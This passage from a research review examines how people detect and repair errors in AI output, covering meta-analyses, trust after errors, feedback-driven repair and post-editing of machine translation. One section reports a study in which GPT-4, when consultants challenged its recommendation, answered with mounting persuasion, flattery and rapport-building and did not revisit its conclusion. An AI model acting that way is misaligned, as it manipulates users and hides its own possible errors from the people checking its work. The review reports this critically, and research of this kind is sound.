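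According to the cost-of-checking argument, forcing can work because it makes unchecked acceptance slower or more laborious, so checking takes less extra effort by comparison. Unlike a highlighted route, forcing does not make checking itself easier, and it adds time or effort to every question, including those the model got right. If a forced step takes 30 seconds, it adds 50 minutes to 100 questions. Even if people catch every error, that is two and a half minutes per error if the model made 20 errors, and 50 minutes if it made only one.

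A more drastic option is to withhold the recommendation and give people only tools for examining the evidence. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, recommendations shifted people's criterion, most of all when accompanied by explanations and uncertainty cues. People who had only a tool for examining the evidence avoided this shift, but they averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

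Users may also resist the methods that protect them best. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants in the forcing experiment performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If an organisation lets staff switch such checks off, or chooses designs by asking users which they prefer, it may well lose the most effective ones.

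## Pooled evidence on task type and error frequency

Experiments differ in their tasks, models and participants, so no single experiment can show how task type or error frequency affects people in general. Pooled analyses can show this better, but most of them measure overall performance rather than the share of errors that people catch.

### Decisions and creative work

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

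People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so on average there was no complementarity. (Chance slightly exaggerates this shortfall, because the benchmark is whichever happened to score higher.)

| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
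| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to establish a gain, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then has to choose between the two decisions.

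Whether people or the AI were better alone made a larger difference. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone scored 55 per cent on the reviews and 81 per cent on the birds. With the AI's help they scored 69 per cent on the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90 per cent on the birds, which was better than either alone.

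When a person has the final say, her accuracy minus the AI's equals the errors she corrected minus the right outputs she spoiled. On the bird images, people therefore corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 (63 per cent). On the reviews, the right outputs they spoiled outnumbered the errors they corrected by four per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

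### A later analysis of generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

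Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The other 91 per cent can't be used to determine whether people would have done better by copying the AI's answer.

The contrast between decision and creation tasks is less clear in the new data. The AI alone was much better than people at decision tasks, while the two were closer on creation tasks. This makes the effect of task type hard to separate from that of relative strength, which may explain some of the 2024 contrast. Vaccaro and colleagues now link complementarity to division of labour, in which people and AI handle different parts of a task. They treat this as a hypothesis, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

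AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, so the analysis depends on people catching a model's errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, checked the extracted figures from 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even if that agent never misses an error, up to about one in ten of all the papers could still contain errors, because it checked only 30.

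Neither meta-analysis isolates what happens when the AI is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that an older meta-analysis did so for medicine, finding that wrong advice from clinical decision-support systems made an incorrect judgement 26 per cent more likely. If this is a relative increase, doctors who would otherwise be wrong in 20 per cent of cases would be wrong in about 25 per cent with wrong advice.

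### Advice compared with a second opinion

Berger and colleagues reanalysed individual decisions from ten datasets, with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on skin cancer, growths in the colon, fake videos, news headlines, product and hotel reviews, and re-arrest. They compared ordinary AI advice with a method they call the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides between them.

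The researchers only simulated this method, by pairing the answers of people who had judged the same case without AI. It was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person in 20 to 49 per cent of cases.

The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. When it was wrong, the tie-breaking method was 11.89 points less accurate than people with advice. This gap comes from the disagreements, which the following table shows per 100 cases.

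| | Cases | Right with advice | Right with a tie-breaker | Right if the AI always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) | 21 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) | 0 |
| All disagreements | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21 |

People with advice mostly kept their own answer. This protected them from wrong advice, but they also turned down two-thirds of the right advice that contradicted them. When the AI was right, the tie-breakers sided with it much more often, since they had no first answer to defend. When the AI was wrong, they made the same mistake more than half the time, because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too.

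Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of advice mainly to people's inability to tell right advice from wrong, and partly to their reluctance to use it. The averages suggest that people with advice differed from the tie-breakers more in reluctance than in that ability. The implied d' was similar, at about 0.4 for people with advice and 0.5 for the tie-breakers, but c, with rejection coded as the hit, was −0.6 for people with advice and 0.3 for the tie-breakers. People with advice could have matched the tie-breakers' accuracy just by accepting contrary advice more readily, but they would then have caught far fewer of the AI's errors.

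The last column of the table also shows that, on average, always siding with the AI would have worked as well as the tie-breaker and needed no second person. The tie-breaker is more useful when nobody knows how good the AI is. On the news headlines, for example, the AI was right only 52 per cent of the time.

### The model behind the comparison

Berger and colleagues express both methods as formulas. Let $p_H$ be a person's accuracy alone and $p_{AI}$ the AI's. If their errors are independent, and a person who agrees with the AI never changes her mind, the two accuracies are

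$$\text{advice} = p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,\text{RSR} + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,\text{RAIR}$$

$$\text{tie-breaker} = p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The first term covers cases in which the person and the AI agree on the right answer. The second covers disagreements in which the person is right, and the third covers those in which the AI is right. The only difference is that the second person's accuracy replaces the two reliance ratios. A tie-breaker therefore helps if the second person's fresh judgement is right more often than the first person's decision to keep or change her answer.

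The insurance clerk settled 42 of her 70 disagreements with the model correctly. A colleague who was right on 70 per cent of these claims would settle 49 correctly, raising final accuracy from 76 to 79.5 per cent. But if the colleague shared the model's errors as much as the real tie-breakers did, she would settle only about 42.5 correctly, barely more than the clerk. Assuming that the colleague's errors are independent of the model's therefore overstates the benefit of a tie-breaker, although predictions based on this assumption still identified the better method in 37 of 41 comparisons.

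Showing people the AI's explanations did not change the overall result. The tie-breaking method did better in 11 of the 16 sets of results with explanations, about equally well in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the hotel-review task, where people alone did little better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers.

### Why some people resist advice and others follow it

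When wrong advice contradicted them, people in these datasets adopted it about 20 per cent of the time. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability, but a gap this large needs a more specific explanation.

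Part of the gap between 80 and 20 per cent arises because the 80 per cent includes people who would have been wrong anyway. By a rough estimate from the first puzzle experiment, people lost 27 of every 47 right answers they would have given alone. That is 57 per cent, still almost three times as high as 20 per cent.

Committing to an answer first probably explains part of the rest. In the study of undergraduates who discussed questions with a language model, people had already given an answer they were confident in, and 16 to 19 per cent dropped it when the model merely stated a wrong one, which is close to the rate in Berger and colleagues' data. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people missed fewer cancers when they searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's markings than when the markings were shown from the start, and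 false alarms did not increase. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images and then saw an AI's verdict. Wrong verdicts lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall but by 9.6 among students, so answering first protects people less when they know little about the task.

But commitment can't be the whole explanation. In four of the ten datasets, people who received advice gave no answer before seeing it, and Berger and colleagues report the same resistance there. They had to estimate it from control groups, using a rule that pushes the estimates down. The colon specialists did give a first answer, but they saw the AI's advice at least two weeks later, when few could have remembered their answers for each of 504 video clips.

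Difficulty also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* examined 122 low-confidence items, where its system depends most on human judgement. Seeing the model's two best candidate answers helped people when the model was right. When the model was wrong, seeing them did not help, and people adopted a wrong answer more than half the time. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this pattern.

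The hotel reviews were also very hard, however, and people used the AI's advice too little on that task. Perhaps their use of advice depends on how difficult a question feels. Someone who can't remember the colour of a cartoon turtle is aware of not knowing it, while someone reading a hotel review can easily form an opinion and be too confident in it.

The evidence on whether people follow advice more often when they choose to ask for it is weaker. People who open a chatbot are probably less sure of their own answer, so a larger share of them would follow the chatbot's. In Kunar's experiment, few people asked for the computer's markings when they had the choice. But people in the film experiments seemed no more wary of advice they had not asked for than of advice they had requested.

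The form of the advice is another possible cause. Most of the AIs in Berger and colleagues' data gave a label or a probability, whereas the chatbot in the puzzle experiments gave a reason. Among the undergraduates, wrong answers changed more than twice as many minds when the model included an argument for them. An experiment could separate these causes by giving everyone the same questions and wrong answers, and randomly varying whether people answer first, whether they have to ask for advice, and whether the advice includes an argument.

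### When errors are rare

People who search for something rare often miss it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for targets such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. Targets appeared in about half of the images in one condition and in 1 to 30 per cent (usually 2 to 5) in the other. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (g = −1.80 for the criterion), but their sensitivity did not change significantly (g = 0.13). Professionals shifted about as much as novices.

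The size of the shift is uncertain, much more so than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a hospital. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers in the workload from about 0.3 to only 1 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. Rarity was not the only difference, because the radiologists knew that the later session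 was a study, but they would probably have tried harder with what they took to be real patients.

Evans and colleagues consider this caution sensible in most of life. It also follows from the formula for the best cutoff if a missed target and a false alarm are equally bad, which they are not in cancer screening.

Fewer errors can get through even when the detection rate is lower. At the rates in this study, 1,000 images would produce 60 misses if 500 of them showed cancer, and three if 10 did.

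### From scans to model outputs

Early research on automation did not isolate the effect of error rarity as clearly. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed high or stayed low than when it alternated between the two every ten minutes. A steady error rate, even a high one, may therefore make people less watchful.

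The diagnosis experiment by von Felten and colleagues varied the pattern of a model's errors but kept their frequency the same. Participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, balanced and dengue-heavy. With the dengue-heavy model, 39 of the 46 participants relied mainly on themselves, compared with seven with the balanced model. Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, so they may have dismissed the frequent dengue diagnoses as implausible even when those diagnoses were right.

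There is little direct evidence that people catch a smaller share of a language model's errors when those errors are rare. The lowest error rate that Anthis and colleagues tested was 10 per cent, which is high compared with how often targets appear in most search experiments. Most of the other language model experiments described so far kept the error rate fixed, often near half.

There are reasons to expect a similar effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a theory in which the rarity of targets changes how much evidence a person needs before reporting one and how long she searches before giving up. Someone who seldom finds a mistake in a model's summaries could easily start reading them faster. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a scan stays in view until the radiologist moves on, unlike the brief signals in older vigilance experiments. A summary does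 too, so the research on scans is the better comparison.

But looking at text or code is not enough to check it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. More frequent errors might not have helped these programmers catch the defects.

The effect may also be smaller for language models because chatbot users seldom learn whether they were right. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the criterion shifted more when people got this feedback after every image. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the shift reversed, and they began to count milder cases as members of the rare category. An editor who rarely sees a real mistake might likewise start to flag harmless wording.

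An organisation could use Evans and colleagues' method to test whether its staff miss more errors when errors are rare. It would add summaries with planted errors to their ordinary work, at a rate of about one in a hundred, and block them before they reached a client. Months later, the same staff would check the same summaries in a batch where half contained errors. A third round, with errors in one summary in ten, would show whether detection falls steadily as errors become rarer.

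## Trust and repair after an error is noticed

After the analyst notices the wrong speed-up in her summary, she still has to recover from the error. She has to get the summary corrected and decide how much to rely on the model for the next one. Most experiments on AI advice end before either step.

### Reliance after an error

Abandoning a tool after an error can do more harm than the error itself if the tool still outperforms its user. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this reaction algorithm aversion in 2015. According to Anthis and colleagues' summary, people stop using simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and they penalise a tool more harshly than they would a human adviser.

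In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to track how people's trust changed over time. A system recommended answers to maths or trivia questions and stated how confident it was. Even a few errors with misleading confidence damaged people's trust and performance, and trust recovered very slowly.

Slow recovery of trust can be reasonable. Suppose the analyst has checked 50 summaries in a row and found them all right, and estimates the model's reliability by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record (a standard rule for small samples). Her estimate is 51/52, or 98.1 per cent. One wrong summary lowers it to 51/53, or 96.2 per cent, and the model then needs another 51 right summaries to return to 98.1 per cent. A sensible person's trust can therefore recover slowly, but it should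 not fall far after a single error if the earlier record was long and good. Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that the loss of trust made people and the system less successful together, which is better evidence of overreaction than slow recovery is.

People can also react too little to errors, like the undergraduates who often switched to a language model's answer just after learning that it had been wrong four times in a row.

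### Bidding for a tool that fails

Anthis and colleagues measured how an AI tool's errors affect later use by asking people to pay to use it. The 577 participants, all US adults, first watched the tool attempt ten project-planning diagrams. For each one, they saw the written prompt and a sketch of the intended diagram, and earned 10 cents if they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

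Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams. Each bid was the most the participant would pay, out of a fixed allowance, for one attempt. A computer then drew a random price. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid it, wrote a prompt and received 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram. If the price was higher, they could not use the tool.

This procedure, which economists call the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, rewards honest bids. If a participant thinks the tool has a 60 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 30 cents to her on average. She might have to pay 35 cents for it if she bids 40, or miss the chance to buy it for 25 if she bids 20.

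The last two columns of the table apply the same arithmetic to the results, ignoring effort and any dislike of risk.

| Failures in ten demonstrations | Mean bid | Chance of success that would justify this bid | Bid that would match the demonstrated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | $0.25 |

More failures led to lower bids, as the researchers had predicted. They used one-sided tests, and on a two-sided test the difference between three and five failures would fall just short of significance.

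After one failure, people bid much less than the tool's record justified. But four more failures lowered the average bid by only 6 cents, when the record would have justified a drop of 20 cents. The low bids are not clear evidence of algorithm aversion, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted they could do it well. Everyone saw at least one failure, so the experiment cannot show whether the first error damages trust the most. It also cannot show whether people would have forgiven a person more readily, because nobody could bid for a human's help.

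Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at tasks people find easy seems less predictable. The mean bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Easy failures did lower people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones.

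Average bids can also hide what people learned. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on complex diagrams should have bid less for those and more for simple ones. The new tasks included two easy diagrams, two hard ones and four in between, so these changes could have cancelled out.

The bids measure how much participants relied on the tool, not how well they detected its errors. Participants saw a summary of the tool's failures before they bid, so they did not have to find any errors themselves. They also bid before the tool had drawn anything, and saw the results only at the end of the study. Someone who could not tell a right diagram from a wrong one could have made the same bids as an expert.

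Noticing an error may make people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or only more suspicious. To find out which, researchers would have to show them further outputs of both kinds and compare their sensitivity (d') and response bias (c) before and after they noticed the error.

### Telling the model what is wrong

The analyst can correct the figure in the summary herself or ask the model to fix it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the wording of such a request matters. They had a model corrupt correct answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, in four ways: it swapped a cause with its effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced one name with another or reversed a logical condition. In one example of an omission, the model removed the condition that limited a database command to deleting inactive accounts, so the command would delete every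 account.

The model that planted each error also simulated the feedback on it by writing three comments: one that only said the answer was wrong, one that identified the problem, and one that explained how to fix it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the corrupted answers.

| Feedback | Errors repaired, Gemini 3 Flash | Errors repaired, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
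| Says that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(The two middle rows come from a smaller sample. The paper's text gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7 per cent without feedback and 77.9 per cent with full feedback, but the gain is similar.)

Telling the smaller model only that something was wrong raised its repair rate by about 10 percentage points. Locating the fault added about 6 more, and giving the correction added another 15. The correction was the most valuable feedback but also the hardest to give, and a user who knows it could often fix the error herself.

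Gemini needed much less help, but with full feedback it still repaired 205 of the roughly 274 answers it failed to repair without feedback. Its high repair rate without feedback may be misleading, because Gemini 3 Flash also planted the errors and may be unusually good at spotting changes it would make itself.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 answers that had drawn comments from real users. With those comments, the repair rate rose from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen. These figures are less certain because another model judged whether each repair had succeeded. Its agreement with human judgments was high on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only 0.24 on the real comments.

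General ratings of quality are a poor substitute for checking whether the error has gone. In the 205 cases where Gemini repaired the answer only when given feedback, a stronger model compared the revisions made with and without feedback and preferred the repaired one just 54.6 per cent of the time. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, and the researchers think these made the stronger model more likely to choose them.

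### Errors in the model's own text

A model may also leave an error in its own answer that it would correct in someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest example, the error was the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. The model pointed out the mistake when the user appeared to have written it, but ended its reply without a correction when the mistake appeared to be its own.

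Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when the error it must correct is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 60 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, but in 21 when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average was 64.5 per cent across 14 open-source models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, because each model could correct many of the same errors in a user's message.

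Tsui proposes that the blind spot arises because these models learned mostly from polished answers, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Two results support this. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, and training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76 per cent. Reasoning models, whose training data contain many more corrections, had a small or negative blind spot, so 64.5 per cent is probably too high an estimate for people who use those models.

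Pasting the summary into a new conversation and presenting it as someone else's work would probably help the analyst less than the blind spot results suggest, because the tested model had not made the errors used in the main experiments. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. A model that makes a mistake often lacks the knowledge to recognise it, wherever the mistake appears.

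### Challenges that meet more persuasion

A user who doubts an answer often asks the model to justify it rather than revise it. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Kellogg, Randazzo and colleagues that Walsh describes in the MIT Sloan School of Management article *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The study tracked 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

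When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, the model apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", and Walsh passes on their advice to check facts outside the chat.

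The number of participants is unclear. Stackpole (2026) reports 244 in *Harvard Business Review*. Perhaps 244 consultants took part and 72 of them challenged the model, but neither account explains the difference.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have a single correct answer. Without one, it is hard to say when GPT-4 should have backed down. People who ask for reasons normally get them, and a good human analyst would also defend a sound recommendation. Walsh does not report how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation after challenging it, so his account of the study shows how the model responded but not how much harm its responses did.

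A better test would include challenges to right answers as well as wrong ones. If a model changes its answer in 80 per cent of cases when the user is right and in 75 per cent when the user is wrong, it is compliant, and mistaken users will often lead it to abandon correct answers. If the figures are 10 and 5 per cent, it rarely changes its answer even when it should. A useful model would change its answer often when the user is right and rarely when the user is wrong. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) investigates both properties, which it calls adaptability and robustness.

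The wording of the challenge may explain why these consultants met resistance while the models in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment usually made the repair. Those models were told to produce a better answer, whereas many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification. The models and tasks also differed greatly, so an experiment to test this would have to vary only the wording. It could present the same model with the same error, followed by "Why did you choose this figure?", "This figure is wrong" or "Change this figure to 2.25".

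### How often users object

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimated how often users openly signal a problem in ordinary conversations. It used a language model to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model found a failure in 63 per cent of them. In 79 per cent of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12 per cent were visible, and the rest were mixed.

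The 79 per cent figure is the share of failures without an overt sign from the user, not the share of errors that users missed. In 63 per cent of all conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign was 50 per cent. Some of those users may have noticed the problem and left, or corrected it in their own document. "Failure" here also includes answers that missed what the user wanted, even if they contained no false statement.

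The labels may also be unreliable, because the two models that agreed on 94 per cent of them could share the same mistakes. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages, and report that failures became much rarer but remained mostly invisible. The failures were almost certain to remain invisible, because no user read the new answers.

Users may question a model less when its output looks finished. The *AI fluency index*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document or a piece of code, with those in which it did not. In the artifact conversations, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning, although they gave it more detailed instructions. Polish is only one possible cause, since people who request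 code have different aims from people who ask questions and may test the code outside the logged conversation.

Counting complaints in a log does not accurately measure how many errors users detected. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted negative feedback from real conversations, a model judged that only 47.9 per cent of it would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest reflected personal preference, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan.

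*ChatBench* (2025) avoids some of these problems by having people use a chatbot to answer questions with known answers. It counts a correction when the chatbot's last answer is wrong and the person's is right, even if the person never objected in the conversation. People corrected Llama-3.1-8b, a small model, much more often than they corrected GPT-4o. The questions that a stronger model gets wrong are probably harder for people too, so this difference does not necessarily mean that they trusted GPT-4o too much.

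### Measuring a whole repair

None of these studies follows an error from the user's first objection to the final text and also records what else changed on the way. A full measure would count the turns the repair took, the errors fixed, the new errors introduced and the good content lost. If a draft contains $E$ errors and $G$ right claims, and the conversation fixes $F$ errors, introduces $N$ new ones and removes or spoils $L$ right claims, then

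$$\text{errors left} = E - F + N \qquad \text{good content kept} = 1 - \frac{L}{G}$$

If a right claim becomes false, it counts in both $N$ and $L$.

Suppose the analyst's summary contains 40 claims, and two are wrong: the speed-up of 2.5 and the four-hour running time calculated from it. The table shows three ways her conversation with the model might go.

| What happens | Challenges | Errors fixed | New errors | Right claims lost | Errors left |
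|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She asks whether the figures are right, and the model defends them | 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 of 38 | 2 |
| She says the speed-up is wrong, and the model rewrites the page | 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 6 of 38 | 1 |
| She supplies 2.25, and the model changes only that figure | 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0 of 38 | 1 |

In the last two conversations, the rewritten page lost six correct claims, and the other page now contradicts itself, because a ten-hour job would take about 4.4 hours at the corrected speed. A researcher who checked only the speed-up would score the two conversations as equally successful.

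New errors are difficult to find in a long revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators said they could not guarantee that the repairs had introduced no new errors. Such errors are easier to find when the researcher planted the initial ones, because the researcher can compare the repaired text with the correct original claim by claim.

The average number of turns to repair an error can mislead, because some users give up before the model makes the repair. Suppose that in 100 conversations the model makes the repair after one challenge in 40 cases, after two in 20, and never in the other 40. Successful repairs take 1.3 challenges on average, but that figure excludes the 40 conversations without a repair. Researchers should therefore report the cumulative share repaired after each number of challenges, here 40 per cent after one and 60 per cent after two, and keep the abandoned conversations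 in the total. They should also record whether users who gave up corrected the text themselves, since the final summary can be correct even if the model never made the repair.

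## Errors that reach finished work

However many turns the conversation with the model takes, the client sees only the summary that the analyst finally sends. The error survival rate is the share of errors in a model's draft that remain in the finished work. If a draft contains $E$ errors and the person fixes $F$ of them, then

$$\text{error survival rate} = \frac{E-F}{E}$$

When each draft contains at most one error, the rate at which errors reach finished work is one minus the correction rate. Errors that the person introduces do not count. An error disappears if the person discards the draft, even if she never noticed the error, so it makes sense to calculate the rate only for drafts that people used and to report how many they discarded.

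### Why the amount of editing is a poor guide

Edit distance, the amount of change between the draft and the final text, barely increases when a correction is as small as changing 2.5 to 2.25. It can also be large when the error remains. Suppose the analyst's draft says, "The new program is 2.5 times as fast as the old one." If she rewrites this as, "Clients who switch will finish their jobs in two-fifths of the time," she changes almost every word but keeps the error.

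The same thing happens in professional editing. Translators often correct machine translations instead of starting from scratch, which is called post-editing. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professionals post-edited social media posts and biomedical abstracts, with half the translators working in Italian and half in Dutch. Some saw only the translation, while others also saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The highlights were based on earlier human editors' corrections, the translation model's own uncertainty or a separate model trained to find errors. Different translators then marked the errors in a sample of the texts before and after editing. These are the results for Italian.

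| Version | Characters changed | Errors in the sample | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | – | 150 | 55 |
| Edited without highlighting | 5% | 98 | 19 |
| Edited with highlighting based on human editors | 12% | 44 | 6 |
| Edited with highlighting based on the model's uncertainty | 13% | 119 | 42 |
| Edited with highlighting from the error-finding model | 16% | 99 | 28 |

The three groups with highlighting changed similar amounts of text, but their finished versions contained from 44 to 119 errors. The translators without highlighting changed the least text, yet had fewer major errors than two of the highlighting groups, which changed more than twice as much. Each group had only three translators, so individual skill may explain some of this. The counts also include errors the translators introduced themselves, so they don't show what share of the original errors remained.

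### Errors that editors leave in place

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, traced what happened to each error. They used three commercial systems to translate abstracts about natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language) from English into French. Sixteen researchers in that field and four people with a background in translation or linguistics edited the translations. Minder and colleagues then annotated 24 translations that both groups had edited. The errors arose naturally in the systems' output. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

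| | Field experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages in the machine translation | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Left unchanged | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| **Error survival rate** | **28%** | **46%** |
| New errors in passages that had been right | 33 | 26 |

The survival rate here includes passages that an editor changed but left wrong, some of which may contain a different error. Without these passages, the rates would be 19 and 37 per cent. Both groups introduced about one new error for every eight they corrected.

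These results are weak evidence that knowledge of the subject matters more than skill in translation. The researchers encouraged the field experts to edit translations of their own papers, so many of them knew what each sentence was supposed to mean. An analyst who summarises someone else's report doesn't have that advantage. The other group was also very small, and all of its most severe errors came from one text by one person.

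In this study, the field experts edited more than the translators and left fewer errors. Across all the texts, they made about 14 to 24 edits per 100 words, depending on the translation system, while the translators made 7 to 11. Among the translators' own texts, however, more editing went with worse results. They made the most edits to the weakest system's output, and their finished versions of it were still the worst, because a bad draft needs more editing and also contains more errors to miss.

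Counting edits is a poor substitute for looking at the errors, because many edits fix nothing. Of the 417 passages that the field experts changed in the annotated texts, 162 had been right already or were still wrong afterwards. An automatic quality score was also a poor substitute. It rose by less than one point after editing in both groups, while the scores based on human annotation rose by 26 and 16 points out of 100.

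Many natural errors in translation are awkward phrases that do little harm. To test serious errors, Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical ones in their texts, such as a missing negation or a pair of swapped numbers. Translators changed 44 per cent of them without highlighting and between 60 and 63 per cent with it. Without highlighting, therefore, at least 56 per cent of the critical errors remained, since a changed passage can still be wrong.

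Whether an error reached the finished translation depended heavily on the kind of error. All six translators who worked without highlighting dealt with a phrase that was not in the original, and five changed a title that the machine had translated too literally. Only one changed the swapped numbers, and three of the four wrong acronyms went unchanged in all six translations. A wrong acronym reads as smoothly as a right one, so translators can catch it only by comparing it with the source.

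One worry about tools that highlight possible errors, such as the one Accenture tested, is that readers may stop checking the rest of the text. These data show no sign of that. The error-finding model highlighted six of the planted errors in both languages, and translators who saw the highlighting changed 78 per cent of them, compared with 61 per cent for translators without it. The model missed three errors in both languages. Translators with highlighting changed 36 per cent of those, and translators without it changed 39 per cent. However, three errors and six translators per group are too few to detect a moderate effect.

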